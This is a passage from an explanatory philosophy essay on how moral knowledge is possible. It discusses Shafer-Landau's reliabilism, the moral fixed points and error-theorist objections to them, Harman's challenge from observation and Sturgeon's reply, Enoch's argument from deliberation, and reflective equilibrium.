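Shafer-Landau thinks that no verdict on a particular act is self-evident, not even the verdict that it would be wrong to blow up the earth tomorrow. Since moral principles hold only other things being equal, a verdict needs some justification beyond them.

In an example from *The moral fixed points* (Cuneo and Shafer-Landau, 2014), a senior academic with a sadistic streak humiliates a junior colleague at a party with a clever and vicious put-down. Suppose also that the junior colleague's contract is about to run out and that the senior academic has a say in renewing it. Another guest concludes that the senior academic acted wrongly. Her verdict depends on the following claims.

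| Claim | What justifies the guest in believing it |
|---|---|
| Other things being equal, it is wrong to taunt the vulnerable for fun. | Understanding the claim and attending to it |
| The remark was a taunt, its target was vulnerable, and the speaker made it for fun. | What she saw and heard, and what she knows about the two men |
| There was therefore something wrong with making the remark. | Inference from the two claims above |
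| Nothing else about the situation excused the remark or outweighed what was wrong with it. | Evidence about the situation, and a reliable way of judging how much each feature of it matters |
| The senior academic acted wrongly. | The reliability of the whole way of thinking that led her to this verdict |

The fourth claim is the difficult one. Perhaps the party was a mock trial at which the junior colleague had asked everyone to insult him. Perhaps the put-down stopped him from talking a friend into a ruinous investment, though the speaker cared only about the joke. The guest can find out in the ordinary way whether such things are true, but she cannot learn how much they matter morally from the facts alone or from the principle about taunting.

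Shafer-Landau turns to reliabilism. If the guest has a settled way of weighing such things that tends to produce true verdicts, then her verdict is justified. She does not have to know or prove that her way of thinking is reliable. If she did, she would need a second method to check the first, and then a third to check the second. We likewise trust our memories without first establishing that they are reliable, which we could hardly do without relying on memory.

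Shafer-Landau thinks people can know particular moral verdicts without inferring them, and he compares moral judgment with the skills of mathematicians, mechanics and teachers of Latin. A good Latin teacher sees that a sentence is wrong before she recalls the rule it breaks. Similarly, someone with enough experience of people may see at once that a joke was cruel. Self-evident principles still play a part, since applying them is one of the reliable methods Shafer-Landau has in mind. The Latin teacher's ability to spot mistakes likewise owes something to the grammar she once learned.

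Reliabilism has well-known problems outside ethics, and they also affect its account of moral knowledge. One is deciding which process to assess. The guest's verdict came from sympathy with a victim, from a quick judgment at a party, and from the moral training of a particular family, and these may not be equally reliable. If we describe the process so narrowly that it happened only once, it counts as perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable depending on whether that one verdict was true.

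The philosopher Laurence BonJour describes a case that raises another problem. Norman is a reliable clairvoyant but has no evidence that he is. When it comes to him that the President is in New York, he believes it, and he is right. Many people think Norman is irrational, even though his process is reliable. A critic could say the same of the guest if she has no idea whether her moral sense is reliable.

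She can reply that her verdicts fit with principles she is independently justified in believing, whereas nothing Norman knows supports his. This is a reasonable answer. If she noticed that she kept excusing cruelty whenever the joke was good, the principle about taunting would give her grounds to distrust herself. But the principles help little with the weighing in the fourth line of the table, where she most needs assurance.

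The comparison with skills has the same limitation. A mechanic can check a diagnosis by seeing whether the car starts after the repair, and someone unsure of a piece of Latin can compare it with Cicero. It is much less clear what the guest could compare her verdict with, apart from other moral judgments. Lillehammer objects more generally to Shafer-Landau's habit of defending ethics by likening it to mathematics, our knowledge of minds and philosophy itself. Philosophers have raised serious doubts about all of these too, so showing that ethics is no worse off than they are is a defence only if they can themselves be defended.

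Shafer-Landau concludes that if people have reliable ways of reaching moral verdicts, they can have moral knowledge, even if they cannot show that they have it. He does not claim to have proved that anyone's moral thinking is reliable, and in the book he offers only preliminary remarks on how to identify reliable processes. A sceptic can accept his conclusion and still ask why anyone's moral thinking should be reliable about facts that do not depend on it.

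### The moral fixed points

The 2003 account also leaves it unclear why understanding a moral principle should justify believing it. In the case of the cousins there is an easy answer, because a first cousin just is the child of a parent's brother or sister. But "wrong" does not seem to be part of the definition of "taunt". Cuneo and Shafer-Landau offered an answer in 2014, when they argued that some substantive moral claims are true because of the nature of moral concepts. They call these claims the moral fixed points. Examples include:

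- It is wrong to slaughter a fellow person for recreation.
- It is wrong to break a promise on which someone is relying, merely for convenience.
- It is wrong to humiliate others simply for pleasure.
- There is some moral reason to help people in distress if doing so is very easy and costs very little.
- The interests of others are sometimes morally weightier than our own.

"Wrong" here means *pro tanto* wrong, which allows that something else might outweigh the wrongness. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau also restrict the claims to beings like us in worlds like ours. In a world where people came back to life shortly after being killed, killing them might not be even *pro tanto* wrong. The two philosophers admit that the list is incomplete and may contain mistakes.

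They think the fixed points distinguish morality from other systems of norms. On their view, rules that permitted killing people for sport might be rules of honour or rules for getting ahead, but not moral rules. They find three further signs that the fixed points are conceptual truths: they are necessarily true if true at all, they are knowable without experience if knowable at all, and denying them bewilders people who understand them. For the last point they quote Street, who rejects realism but has written that it seems "almost crazy" to deny that it is wrong to slaughter a baby in front of its captive mother.

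A realist can use truths about concepts only if those truths don't depend on us. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau secure this independence by adopting what they call the traditional view of concepts, which they trace from Aristotle to the German logician Gottlob Frege. On this view, concepts are abstract ways of thinking about things, and they exist whether or not anyone uses them. English speakers could have used the word "wrong" to mean "purple", but the concept of being wrong could not have been about anything except wrongness. Concepts therefore have essences. If the essence of the concept "wrong" requires that whatever counts as recreational slaughter also counts as wrong, then it is a conceptual truth that recreational slaughter is wrong, regardless of what anyone approves or disapproves of.

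It is odd to suppose that the concept of wrongness contains information about human beings, who might never have existed. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau answer with a chain of concepts. "Wrong" applies only to the conduct of rational agents, and rational agents must be able to form and carry out intentions. Ordinary human beings are such agents, and they are by nature mortal and capable of pain. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau concede that this chain shows only how the concept could have implications for beings like us, not that the wrongness of slaughtering such beings for fun is a conceptual truth. To support that further claim, they rely mainly on the signs of conceptual truth and on how much their theory would explain if it were right.

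Cuneo and Shafer-Landau also give up Moore's open-question argument in its original form. If the fixed points are conceptual truths, it is not an open question whether killing people for fun is wrong. They prefer to test proposed identities one at a time. For instance, an act might cause great pain without being wrong, which is some evidence that wrongness is not the property of causing great pain.

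### What the fixed points would explain

If the fixed points are conceptual truths, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau can answer the objection that we cannot know moral facts because such facts do not cause our beliefs. The fact that whatever is actual is possible has no effect on anything, but we know it because we grasp the concepts "actual" and "possible" well enough and base our belief on that grasp. They think we know that recreational slaughter is wrong in the same way. Realists can therefore use whatever turns out to be the best general account of conceptual knowledge.

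Cuneo and Shafer-Landau give a similar answer to the evolutionary argument that Street and others press. According to that argument, natural selection gave us moral beliefs that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if these beliefs also matched stance-independent moral truths. They reply that the coincidence seems remarkable only if the moral truths could have been anything. If every possible morality for beings like us includes the fixed points, people who believe them cannot have missed the truth entirely.

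A critic could answer that evolution may have made us mistake useful beliefs for conceptual truths. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau think this is much less plausible than the original argument, because sorting conceptual truths from other claims is an abstract skill, like doing set theory, and is unlikely to have helped anyone have more children. But this reply may overlook an easier objection. Evolution could have influenced which concepts we have without affecting our skill in sorting claims. Creatures with a different evolutionary history might have used another concept to guide and criticize one another's conduct, and been just as good at seeing what followed from it.

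Cuneo and Shafer-Landau attribute the denial of a fixed point to what they call a conceptual deficiency, and they conclude that disagreement about the fixed points need not undermine anyone's knowledge of them. A nihilist who denies all the fixed points may lack the concept of wrongness, grasp it inadequately, be confused about it, or fail to acknowledge what plainly follows from it. This last failure need not involve confusion. They think it might affect someone deeply impressed by Mackie's arguments, or someone like Hermann Göring, the Nazi leader, who said that his ardent love for his people justified the slaughter he had ordered.

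Even if all of this succeeds, it explains how we know only a small part of morality. The fixed points are claims that hardly anyone disputes, and they do not settle whether to permit euthanasia or how much to give to charity. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau acknowledge that they still need to explain how we know other moral truths. The guest at the party could use a fixed point in the first line of the table, but she would still need reliable judgment for the fourth.

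### The coherent fanatic

A fanatic might be intelligent and well informed, with beliefs that fit together perfectly. He might think it is admirable to humiliate the weak, and this might seem evident to him when he reflects on it. He could say that we reject it because we are squeamish or have not understood what weakness is. If we can appeal to self-evidence, it is hard to see why he can't.

On Shafer-Landau's 2003 account, a fanatic who believes that humiliating the weak is admirable can claim that this is self-evident, but he is mistaken. Finding a claim compelling does not make it self-evident, and understanding this one gives him no justification for believing it. If we are right about cruelty, we are justified and he is not, even if our states of mind are alike. Shafer-Landau can say this consistently because he never claimed that people can always tell when they have moral knowledge.

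Cuneo and Shafer-Landau use the fixed points to explain where immoralists go wrong. These are people, such as Nietzsche in some moods, who celebrate power and deny that compassion is a virtue. An immoralist who calls humiliating the weak "admirable" may be using the word in a non-moral sense, perhaps to mean that it serves his aims. If so, he has not contradicted us about morality, although he still disagrees with us about what to do. If he means that it is morally admirable, he has made a conceptual mistake. They deny that this diagnosis is uncharitable, because almost everyone thinks that the immoralist has gone wrong somehow, and he could make this mistake while being brilliant, knowledgeable and perfectly consistent in pursuing his aims.

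The fanatic will probably be unmoved, and he could make the same diagnosis of us. That alone does not refute Shafer-Landau, since someone who insists that 2 + 3 = 6 can also accuse everyone else of confusion. But the comparison with arithmetic is limited, because someone who gets sums wrong soon faces practical problems, such as running out of money, while the fanatic may never encounter anything he has to recognize as a mistake. Shafer-Landau has explained how we could know something that the fanatic does not, but he has not given a neutral observer any reason to think that we are the ones who know it.

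### Philosophers who deny that anything is wrong

Error theorists are a harder case than the fanatic, because they usually share everyone else's horror of cruelty. They deny the fixed points only because they deny that anything is right or wrong. Evers and Streumer's objection that Mackie understood moral concepts perfectly well applies to all of them. In *The Moral Fixed Points*, a reply to the original article, Ingram (2015) had already argued that the fixed-points theory is put in doubt just by implying that error theorists have a deficient grasp of moral concepts. Kyriacou (2017) answered Ingram in *Moral Fixed Points and Conceptual Deficiency*.

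Cuneo and Shafer-Landau say that error theorists can deny a conceptual truth without being silly, because a conceptual truth can be far from obvious. Before 1963 many philosophers thought that a justified true belief was always knowledge, though they understood the word "knowledge" as well as anyone. Then Edmund Gettier described justified beliefs that were true only by luck, rather like the driver's belief about the barn. Sophisticated arguments could similarly have led error theorists to miss a conceptual truth. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau also think it is bad method to rely on a much more disputable premise, such as the claim that nobody has reasons independent of what they want, to reject the claim that slaughtering people for fun is wrong.

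The comparison with knowledge raises some difficulty for Shafer-Landau's view. Gettier's examples persuaded most philosophers almost as soon as they read them, but error theorists have been thinking about slaughter and torture from the beginning without changing their minds.

Evers and Streumer explain why a conceptual truth about morality does not establish that anything is wrong. Suppose a Christian thinks that a faith must teach that God rewards benevolence to count as Christianity. Even if she is right, it does not follow that God rewards benevolence, because there may be no God. At most it is a conceptual truth that *if* God rewards anything, he rewards benevolence. Likewise, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau may be right that a system of norms that permits slaughtering people for fun is not a morality. But all that follows is that *if* anything is wrong, slaughtering people for fun is wrong,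 and Mackie could have agreed with that.

Mackie could also have accepted the other signs of conceptual truth, saying that the fixed points would be necessary if true and knowable without experience if knowable at all. Evers and Streumer suggest that people may be bewildered when someone denies the fixed points simply because they find error theory hard to accept emotionally. Streumer has defended an error theory about all judgments of what people ought to do or have reason to do, but he has also argued that nobody can believe it, and he does not believe it himself.

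Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could point out that we don't add "if anything is a bachelor" before saying that unmarried men are bachelors. Evers and Streumer have a good answer. Being an unmarried man is all it takes to be a bachelor, whereas an act of slaughter can be wrong only if there is such a thing as wrongness, which error theorists deny. Without the "if" in the moral case, the existence of wrongness would also be remarkably easy to prove, since it would follow from a truth about concepts and the historical fact that some people have killed for fun.

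So the fixed points do not refute error theory. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau never said they did, since they aimed to show what realists can say in their own defence. But Evers and Streumer's objection weakens that defence too. If only the conditional claims are conceptual truths, then we can know what would be wrong if anything were by grasping our concepts, but realists still need some other way of knowing that anything is wrong.

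### Concepts and reasons

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could insist that wrongness requires nothing in the world beyond such things as the slaughter itself. Evers and Streumer think this reply is incompatible with the pair's realism. They imagine an anti-moralist who lacks our concept of wrongness but has the concept "wrong-anti", which plays the same part in his life that wrongness plays in ours. He avoids what he judges to be wrong-anti and blames people who do it. He takes it to be a conceptual truth that it is wrong-anti to stop people from slaughtering others for fun.

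We want to say that people should be guided by "wrong" rather than "wrong-anti". But the anti-moralist has his own concept of "should", and he says that people should-anti be guided by "wrong-anti". If we call him irrational, he can reply that we are irrational-anti. Most non-naturalists would say that wrongness is a real property and wrongness-anti is not. But if wrongness required only a concept and some natural facts that fall under it, wrongness-anti would exist for the same reason. The anti-moralist's truths would then be as good as ours, a result realists want to avoid.

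A related objection is that even a genuine conceptual truth about morality might give nobody a reason to be moral. In chess, a player whose king is in check must get out of check, and anyone who denies this does not understand the game. But someone who does not want to play can still ignore the rule. David Killoren argued in 2016 that the fixed points give us no reason to care about morality and are therefore normatively irrelevant.

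Cuneo and Shafer-Landau anticipate this problem and ask why we should commit ourselves to morality rather than to "schmorality", a rival system without some of the central fixed points. They decline to answer, saying that every form of moral realism faces the question and that their version makes it no harder. They may be right, but this limits how much moral knowledge the fixed points can explain. Shafer-Landau believes that moral facts necessarily give people reasons to act. On this account, we might learn which acts are wrong through conceptual competence, but we would need some other source of knowledge to learn that their wrongness matters.

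Richard Swinburne's use of the fixed points seems to fit them better. In *How to Define 'Moral Realism'*, Swinburne (2024) says that an action is morally good if it is overall important to do because of a universalizable principle that belongs to a system containing almost all of certain moral fixed points. We arrive at such a system by starting from the beliefs we happen to have and adjusting them until they fit together. On this definition, the fixed points help to settle which principles count as moral. Whether it is important to act on a principle is a separate question, and someone who could recite every fixed point might still have to be convinced that it is.

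### Later work on concepts and intuitions

The 2014 article does not defend the traditional view of concepts, though everything in it depends on that view. Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau have since tried to supply a defense. In "Moral Conceptual Truths" (2023) they develop the idea that conceptual truths hold because of the essences of concepts, and they devote an appendix of *The Moral Universe* to the traditional view. A better theory of concepts would help answer philosophers who doubt that there are any conceptual truths, but it would not obviously help answer Evers and Streumer, who are willing to grant that concepts have essences and question only what follows from the essence of "wrong".

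*The Moral Universe* also makes wrongness part of the essence of certain acts, whereas the 2014 account treated the wrongness of recreational slaughter as part of the essence of a concept. The later account relies less on our concepts, but it raises a new problem about knowledge, because a person can understand a concept very well without knowing the essence of the thing it stands for. People had a good concept of gold long before anyone had heard of protons. Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau address how we know essences in "Pricean Reflection" (2023), named after Richard Price, an eighteenth-century Welsh philosopher who thought that we grasp right and wrong by reason.

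They have also defended moral intuitions without relying on conceptual truth. In "Trusting Moral Intuitions" (2020) they argue that our intuitions deserve trust because they come from a shared practice that is in good working order. They assess the whole practice of having intuitions, comparing them with other people's and correcting them, rather than one guest's reaction at a party. This gives the guest more support than bare reliabilism did, since she may know a good deal about the practice she grew up in, whereas Norman knew nothing about the source of his beliefs.

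Eklund and Michaelson have raised several worries about this social version of intuitionism, and Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau replied in 2023. Part of the dispute concerns the comparison that Shafer-Landau and his coauthors draw between relying on moral intuitions and relying on perception. Both practices are old and widespread, and both include ways of correcting mistakes. But a community can correct its members thoroughly and still be wrong, as slave-owning societies were when they taught children to get over their pity for slaves. By contrast, a community that misjudges the depth of a river will discover its mistake when someone tries to wade across.

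## Whether moral claims can be tested by observation

Nobody can test a moral belief as directly as they can test a belief about a river's depth by wading across. Some philosophers have concluded that moral claims do not describe the world. Others allow that they may describe it but doubt that we have any evidence for them.

### The verification criterion

In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), Ayer held that a sentence states a fact about the world only if some possible observation would bear on whether it is true. "The judge jailed an innocent man" meets this condition because witnesses could provide evidence for or against it. Adding that the judge acted wrongly makes no further claim that a witness could confirm, so Ayer took it to express a feeling.

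Ayer's criterion, that only verifiable sentences state facts, fails its own test. No observation bears on whether it is true, and it isn't true by definition, since people who reject it understand the word "fact". Ayer could offer it as a recommendation about how to use words, but a moral realist can decline it.

The verification principle also proved very hard to state. If Ayer had demanded conclusive verification, he would have ruled out the laws of nature, because nobody can examine every piece of copper. He therefore required only that a claim, together with some other premises, imply an observation that those premises do not imply alone. But any claim can meet this condition. For example, "punishing the innocent is wrong" and the premise "if punishing the innocent is wrong, this cup is blue" together imply that the cup is blue, which the premise does not imply alone. Ayer tightened the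 rule in 1946, but three years later the logician Alonzo Church showed that the new version still counted practically any sentence or its negation as verifiable.

The blue cup example is a trick, but scientists do test their claims in combination. An astronomer needs assumptions about light and telescopes to predict what she will see from her estimate of a planet's mass. Moral claims also have observable consequences when combined with other claims. Anyone who believes that no decent person would order a massacre, and that a certain general was decent, should expect to find no such order from him in the archives.

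### Harman's challenge

The American philosopher Gilbert Harman made a better objection, about evidence rather than meaning. In *Ethics and observation* (1977), he grants that people make moral observations. Someone who turns a corner and sees children pour gasoline on a cat and set it alight can see that this is wrong without having to work it out. She needs some moral beliefs to see this, just as she needs to know something about children, cats and fire to see that children are burning a cat. All observation depends on background beliefs, so moral observation is not peculiar in this respect.

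Harman thinks scientific and moral observations differ in what explains them. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." His thought is evidence for his theory only because the best explanation of why he had it includes a real proton, which caused the trail he saw. If his training and expectations explained the thought equally well, it would not be evidence of a proton. To explain the onlooker's thought that the children are acting wrongly, we need to assume that they are burning a cat and that she has a certain moral sensibility, perhaps from her upbringing. We do not seem to need to assume also that burning the cat really is wrong.

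"Observation" can mean either what a person observes or her act of observing it, and the point is easy to miss if the two are confused. The principle that needless suffering is wrong may well explain why burning the cat is wrong, but it does not seem to explain why the onlooker thought so. Harman considers the possibility that the children burned the cat because it was wrong, so that the wrongness helped to cause what the onlooker saw. But he thinks that their belief that it was wrong would explain their action, and that they would have acted the same way if the belief had been false.

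These considerations suggest the following argument:

1. We can have evidence for claims of a certain sort only if such claims sometimes help to explain why we observe what we observe.
2. Moral claims never help to explain why we observe anything.
3. So we have no evidence for our moral opinions.

The argument is valid, and its conclusion is an undercutting defeater, since it gives no reason to think that burning cats is acceptable. Harman himself says premise 1 is too strong. Facts about the average American never explain what anyone observes about a particular American. We still have plenty of evidence for these facts, because they consist of facts about particular Americans, whom we can count. Colours are a less exact example. Even if physicists could explain colour vision entirely in terms of surfaces, light and nerves, we would still say that a thing looks green because it is yellow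 and the light on it is blue, since that explanation is much simpler.

Moral facts might similarly consist of facts that do explain observations. Harman objects that nobody can define moral facts precisely in terms of such facts, as we can define an average, and that they do not seem useful in everyday explanations, as colours are. An explanation that mentions the onlooker's moral views instead always seems more accurate. He concludes that ethics is problematic and that we have to take seriously the possibility that there are no moral facts, but he does not claim to have proved that there are none.

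Shafer-Landau thinks natural facts entirely constitute moral facts, but he would still have difficulty using Harman's solution. There is no agreed rule for getting from the cat's pain to the wrongness of burning it, as there is for a census-taker getting from individual people to the average.

### Whether moral facts explain anything

The philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon denies premise 2. People often explain events by citing moral facts. For example, historians may say that Hitler ordered the extermination of the Jews because he was morally depraved. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Ethics* sets out Sturgeon's test for whether such explanations are idle. If an assumption is completely irrelevant to explaining an event, then even if the assumption had been false, the event would still have happened and we could have explained it just as well.

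The moral facts pass the test in all three cases. If Hitler had not been depraved, he would have lacked his racism, paranoia and self-importance, and he would not have given the order. If slavery in the United States had been less bad, it would have involved less suffering, and the movement against it would probably have grown more slowly. Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2021) supposes that the children had been petting the cat, in which case nobody would have thought they were doing anything wrong.

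The wrongness of an act does not always help explain why someone judges it wrong. Someone who hates children, and assumes that any child having fun is up to no good, might see some children burning a cat and condemn them. He would have condemned them whatever they were doing, so the wrongness of burning the cat plays no part in explaining his judgment.

Harman's supporters can object that Sturgeon has changed too much. They want to keep the natural facts fixed, including the children, the gasoline and the dying cat, and suppose only that burning the cat was not wrong. The onlooker would surely still have condemned it. Sturgeon accepts this, but points out that imagining such a case means imagining that our background moral beliefs are wildly mistaken. Protons do no better than wrongness on this version of the test. If the physicist's background theory were also wildly mistaken, so that vapour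 trails had nothing to do with protons, he would still have thought he saw a proton even with no proton there.

This is a good answer to Harman's claim that ethics differs from physics, but a fact can pass Sturgeon's test without explaining the outcome. If a car's engine had not been humming, the car would not have moved, because the engine would have been off. But the hum does not drive the wheels. Perhaps Hitler's depravity is like the hum, and his racism and paranoia fully explain what he did. Sturgeon's defenders can reply that a more general explanation is sometimes better. Slavery took different forms on different plantations, and saying that people turned against it because it was so unjust may capture something that a list of particular cruelties would leave out.

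A more serious limitation is that Sturgeon assumes for the sake of argument that there are moral facts and that we are roughly right about them. A fanatic who admires the humiliation of the weak can make the same assumption about his own moral beliefs. He can say that if a certain humiliation had not been admirable, it would have been an act of kindness, and he would not have admired it. On his assumptions, its admirable quality helps explain his admiration. Sturgeon has shown that people who already hold moral beliefs need not think that moral facts explain nothing, but he hasn't given a neutral observer evidence for any of those beliefs.

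Geoffrey Brennan and Sayre-McCord challenge critics from the believer's point of view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they address anyone who thinks that a belief is justified only if it is suitably sensitive to the truth. Such a person cannot say that she is justified in believing it is wrong to burn the cat and also that the act's wrongness has nothing to do with why she believes this. So she cannot agree with Harman about explanation and keep her moral opinions as they were.

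### Whether moral facts have to explain anything

Shafer-Landau replies differently, conceding much of what Harman says about causes. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds in his 2003 book that descriptive facts do all the causing, but that moral facts still figure in explanations that are not fundamentally causal. He then denies that a fact has to cause anything in order to be real.

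Some good explanations are not causal. Seven unbroken eggs cannot be shared equally between two people because seven is an odd number, but its oddness has no causal effect on the eggs. Likewise, the children's act was wrong because it caused great pain for the sake of amusement, and this explanation does not imply that the wrongness itself caused anything. Harman can accept all of this, since he never denied that moral principles might explain moral facts. His objection is that neither the principles nor the facts seem to explain our beliefs.

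One worry is that if a fact can be real without explaining anything we observe, people can believe in whatever they like. In *Moral and theological realism*, Shafer-Landau (2007) considers whether an argument from lack of causal and explanatory power counts equally against God and against moral facts. He thinks it does not, and that moral realists and theists are vulnerable in quite different ways. One difference is that most believers say God created the world and acts in it, so their view depends partly on whether anything in the world needs God to explain it, whereas hardly anyone thinks moral facts created anything.

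In *The Explanatory Challenge: Moral Realism Is No Better Than Theism* (2018), Dan Baras finds Shafer-Landau's response implausible as it stands. Some theists believe in a God who never intervenes, and they could also say that their God was never meant to explain observations. If that defence seems too easy for them, realists have to explain why it is not too easy for moral facts.

Elizabeth Tropman's *Making Sense of Explanatory Objections to Moral Realism* considers several reasons for requiring moral facts to explain things, and concludes that none of them reveals a special problem for realists. In *Moral Explanations of Moral Beliefs*, Tilley (2020) criticizes one of her replies, which he places in a long tradition of trying to show that a sceptical challenge is misconceived. Even if Tropman is right, a realist who dismisses this requirement has removed an objection without offering any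 evidence.

### Enoch's argument from deliberation

Enoch tries to give a positive reason for believing in stance-independent moral truths. He presents the argument in *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism* and develops it in *Taking Morality Seriously*. He agrees that we should believe only in things we need, but he thinks we might need them for deciding what to do as well as for explaining the world.

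Suppose a nurse is wondering whether to report a colleague's dangerous mistake. She is not trying to predict what she will do, and she doesn't think she might as well toss a coin. She is trying to find out which choice is better supported by reasons, and if she became convinced that there was nothing to find out, her efforts would seem pointless to her. Enoch concludes that deliberating commits her to normative truths, which are truths about what people ought to do or have reason to do. He calls them irreducible because he thinks they are not just facts of some other kind, such as facts about what she wants. Worsnip, in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*, lays out the argument roughly like this:

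1. If we cannot rationally give up a project, and we need something in order to pursue it, then we are justified in believing that this thing exists.
2. We cannot rationally give up deliberating about what to do.
3. We need irreducibly normative truths in order to deliberate.
4. So we are justified in believing that there are such truths.

We "need" something for a project, in the sense used here, if doing without it would remove or greatly weaken our reason for engaging in the project.

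Enoch supports his first premise with a general theory of justification. We cannot prove that our senses are trustworthy, but Enoch thinks we are justified in relying on them because they are our only chance of finding our way around the world, and we can hardly stop trying to do that. He says the same about inference to the best explanation, the method that leads physicists to believe in electrons. Good explanations might not tend to be true in our universe, but if they don't, no other method would help us explain it.

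Worsnip grants this theory but argues that it does not support the premise. Explaining things involves inferring that the best explanation is true, so anyone who has to explain things has to use that method. The nurse deliberates by considering the danger to patients and the harm to her colleague. She can do this without using any method that leads from "deliberation requires normative truths" to "there are normative truths." She might make that inference if she were doing philosophy, but she does not have to do philosophy.

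Enoch could say instead that the method the nurse has to use is ordinary reasoning about what she ought to do. Worsnip replies that Enoch needs to infer what exists from what deliberation requires, and this method does not support that inference. A realist might still welcome the suggestion, because it would directly justify the nurse in concluding that she ought to report the mistake. But constructivists can also say that she ought to report it. A follower of Street could deliberate by asking what follows from her own values, and she might get the answer wrong. This makes Enoch's third premise doubtful, at least if "irreducibly" is meant to rule out truths that depend on what people value.

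We can also need something that does not exist. Perhaps nobody can deliberate without believing in a strong kind of free will, but this doesn't seem to be evidence that we have it. Enoch answers that the universe might not be explanation-friendly either, and we rely on explanations anyway. Philosophers are still revising and defending the argument. In *Indispensability Arguments in Metaethics*, Enoch answers critics who compare it with similar arguments about numbers. In *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification*, Kelley argues that people like us have to believe in irreducibly normative facts to be successful inquirers. She hopes this avoids a theory of justification as pragmatic as Enoch's.

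Even if Enoch is right, the nurse learns only that some stance-independent moral truths exist. She still has to find out whether she should report her colleague, just as physicists who trust their best explanations still have to find out whether those explanations include electrons.

### Reflective equilibrium in place of experiment

Most moral philosophers would recommend seeking reflective equilibrium by working back and forth between principles and judgments about cases, revising either until they fit together. Harman's example of a principle that can fail such a test is that you should always choose to have five people alive and one dead rather than one alive and five dead.

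In the first case, an emergency room doctor can either save one badly injured patient by devoting everything to him, or save five others and let him die. It seems right to save the five, as the principle implies. In the second case, five patients each need a different organ, and a healthy man who has come in for tests is a match for all of them. The principle implies that the doctor should cut him up for his organs. Almost everyone thinks that would be wrong, so the principle needs revising.

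One revision is to save the greater number, but never by killing anyone. This fits both cases, because the doctor in the emergency room only fails to save the sixth patient. But Philippa Foot described the driver of a runaway tram who can run over five people on one track or steer onto another, where he will kill one. Most people think he may steer, which the revised principle forbids. A second revision would forbid killing a person only when his death or his body is the means of saving the others. The driver does not need anyone on the other track, whereas the surgeon needs the healthy man's organs. This revision fits all three cases, though a new case could still count against it.

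Sometimes a person revises the judgment instead of the principle. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* quotes Rawls's remark that a person who meets an appealing conception of justice may revise her judgments to match it, even if it did not fit them exactly at first. A committed utilitarian might therefore keep the original principle and conclude that the doctor should take the organs. The method allows this as long as the utilitarian considers what would be lost by giving up such a firm conviction.

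The article describes a narrow version of reflective equilibrium, which includes only a person's moral judgments and the principles that organize them. A wide version also includes rival principles, the arguments for them, and relevant theories, such as those about human psychology. Philosophers disagree about which judgments to start from. One permissive view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, is that intuitions are simply opinions, some more firmly held than others, with no special authority.

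Testing a moral principle against a case resembles an experiment in one respect, since the case can surprise us and make us give up a principle we were attached to. But Harman observes that the doctor's case was only a thought experiment, in which we compared a principle with our own feelings. Physicists do thought experiments too, relying on a trained sense of what ought to happen, but they can also go into the laboratory and find out that this sense was wrong.

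Reflective equilibrium does not remove the worry that a coherent set of moral beliefs could be false. Two people who start from different judgments could reach incompatible principles, and each would seem to be justified. According to a Harvard University handout, Scanlon replies that someone who learns of such a case must ask why they diverged. This is sensible because if the other person misunderstood the facts or had an interest in the outcome, there is a reason to discount her view. But if the two people found different things evident from the start, asking why may not reveal who was mistaken.

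Shafer-Landau now makes a version of this complaint. In *Is There A Sound Philosophical Method?*, Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau (2024) say that even wide reflective equilibrium does not put people on track to achieve "even a modicum of accuracy." They add that it may still lead someone to truth or knowledge. Their main objection is that it does not ensure understanding, which they consider the ultimate goal of theoretical philosophy. Shafer-Landau's own 2003 account of moral knowledge relied partly on this kind of adjustment and partly on self-evident principles.

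The three philosophers propose replacing reflective equilibrium with a method in which a theory must first accommodate and explain the data, or defend not doing so. By data they mean considerations that inquirers collectively have good reason to believe before they start theorizing. The theory should then defend and explain its own claims and fit them together with our best picture of the world. Virtues such as simplicity matter only as a tie-breaker, if at all.

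This is an improvement because it rules out starting from just any opinion. But it leaves the hardest part, showing which starting beliefs are reasonable, to the theory of data. If people have good reason to believe from the outset that it is wrong to cut up the healthy patient, then a moral theory has a well-supported belief to explain. A sceptic wants to know what that reason is, and Shafer-Landau has to appeal to self-evidence or to the trustworthiness of our intuitions. When readers asked for examples of progress made with the new method, he said it was too new to have proved itself and referred them to *The Moral Universe*, in which he and his coauthors apply it to morality.

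### Mathematics, logic and the norms of evidence

Realists often reply to these objections that we know many things without observing them. Nobody has seen the number 12 or been affected by it, but we know that 5 + 7 = 12. If such knowledge is possible, they argue, our inability to see wrongness does not rule out moral knowledge.

Harman anticipated this comparison between morality and mathematics and rejected it. Physicists use mathematics to explain what they observe, so their observations indirectly support the mathematics, whereas nobody seems to need a purely moral assumption to explain an observation. But this makes the evidence for mathematics depend rather oddly on physics. Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, and his proof would have been just as good if no physicist had ever used real numbers. Harman could reply that such results follow from principles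 physicists do use, though this is hard to believe of everything set theorists accept.

A better reason to doubt the comparison is that mathematicians have proofs. Someone who doubts a theorem can check the proof line by line, or have a computer do it, and people who do this nearly always come to agree that the theorem follows from the axioms. Moral arguments can be just as valid, but people find it harder to agree on their premises. Mathematicians cannot prove their axioms either, but they argue about them far less often.

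Logic is a closer parallel, because even the rules of proof may depend on something like reflective equilibrium. *Reflective Equilibrium*, an article on Encyclopedia.com, recounts that Nelson Goodman introduced the method in 1955, though not under that name, to explain how we justify rules of inference. We accept a rule because it fits the particular inferences we find acceptable, and we accept those inferences because they follow the rules. Goodman admitted that this "looks flagrantly circular", but thought it was all the justification we needed. If he was right, moral philosophers can't be faulted for reasoning in the same way. A critic can reply that nobody can reason at all without some logic, whereas error theorists such as Mackie seem to manage well without believing that anything is morally wrong.

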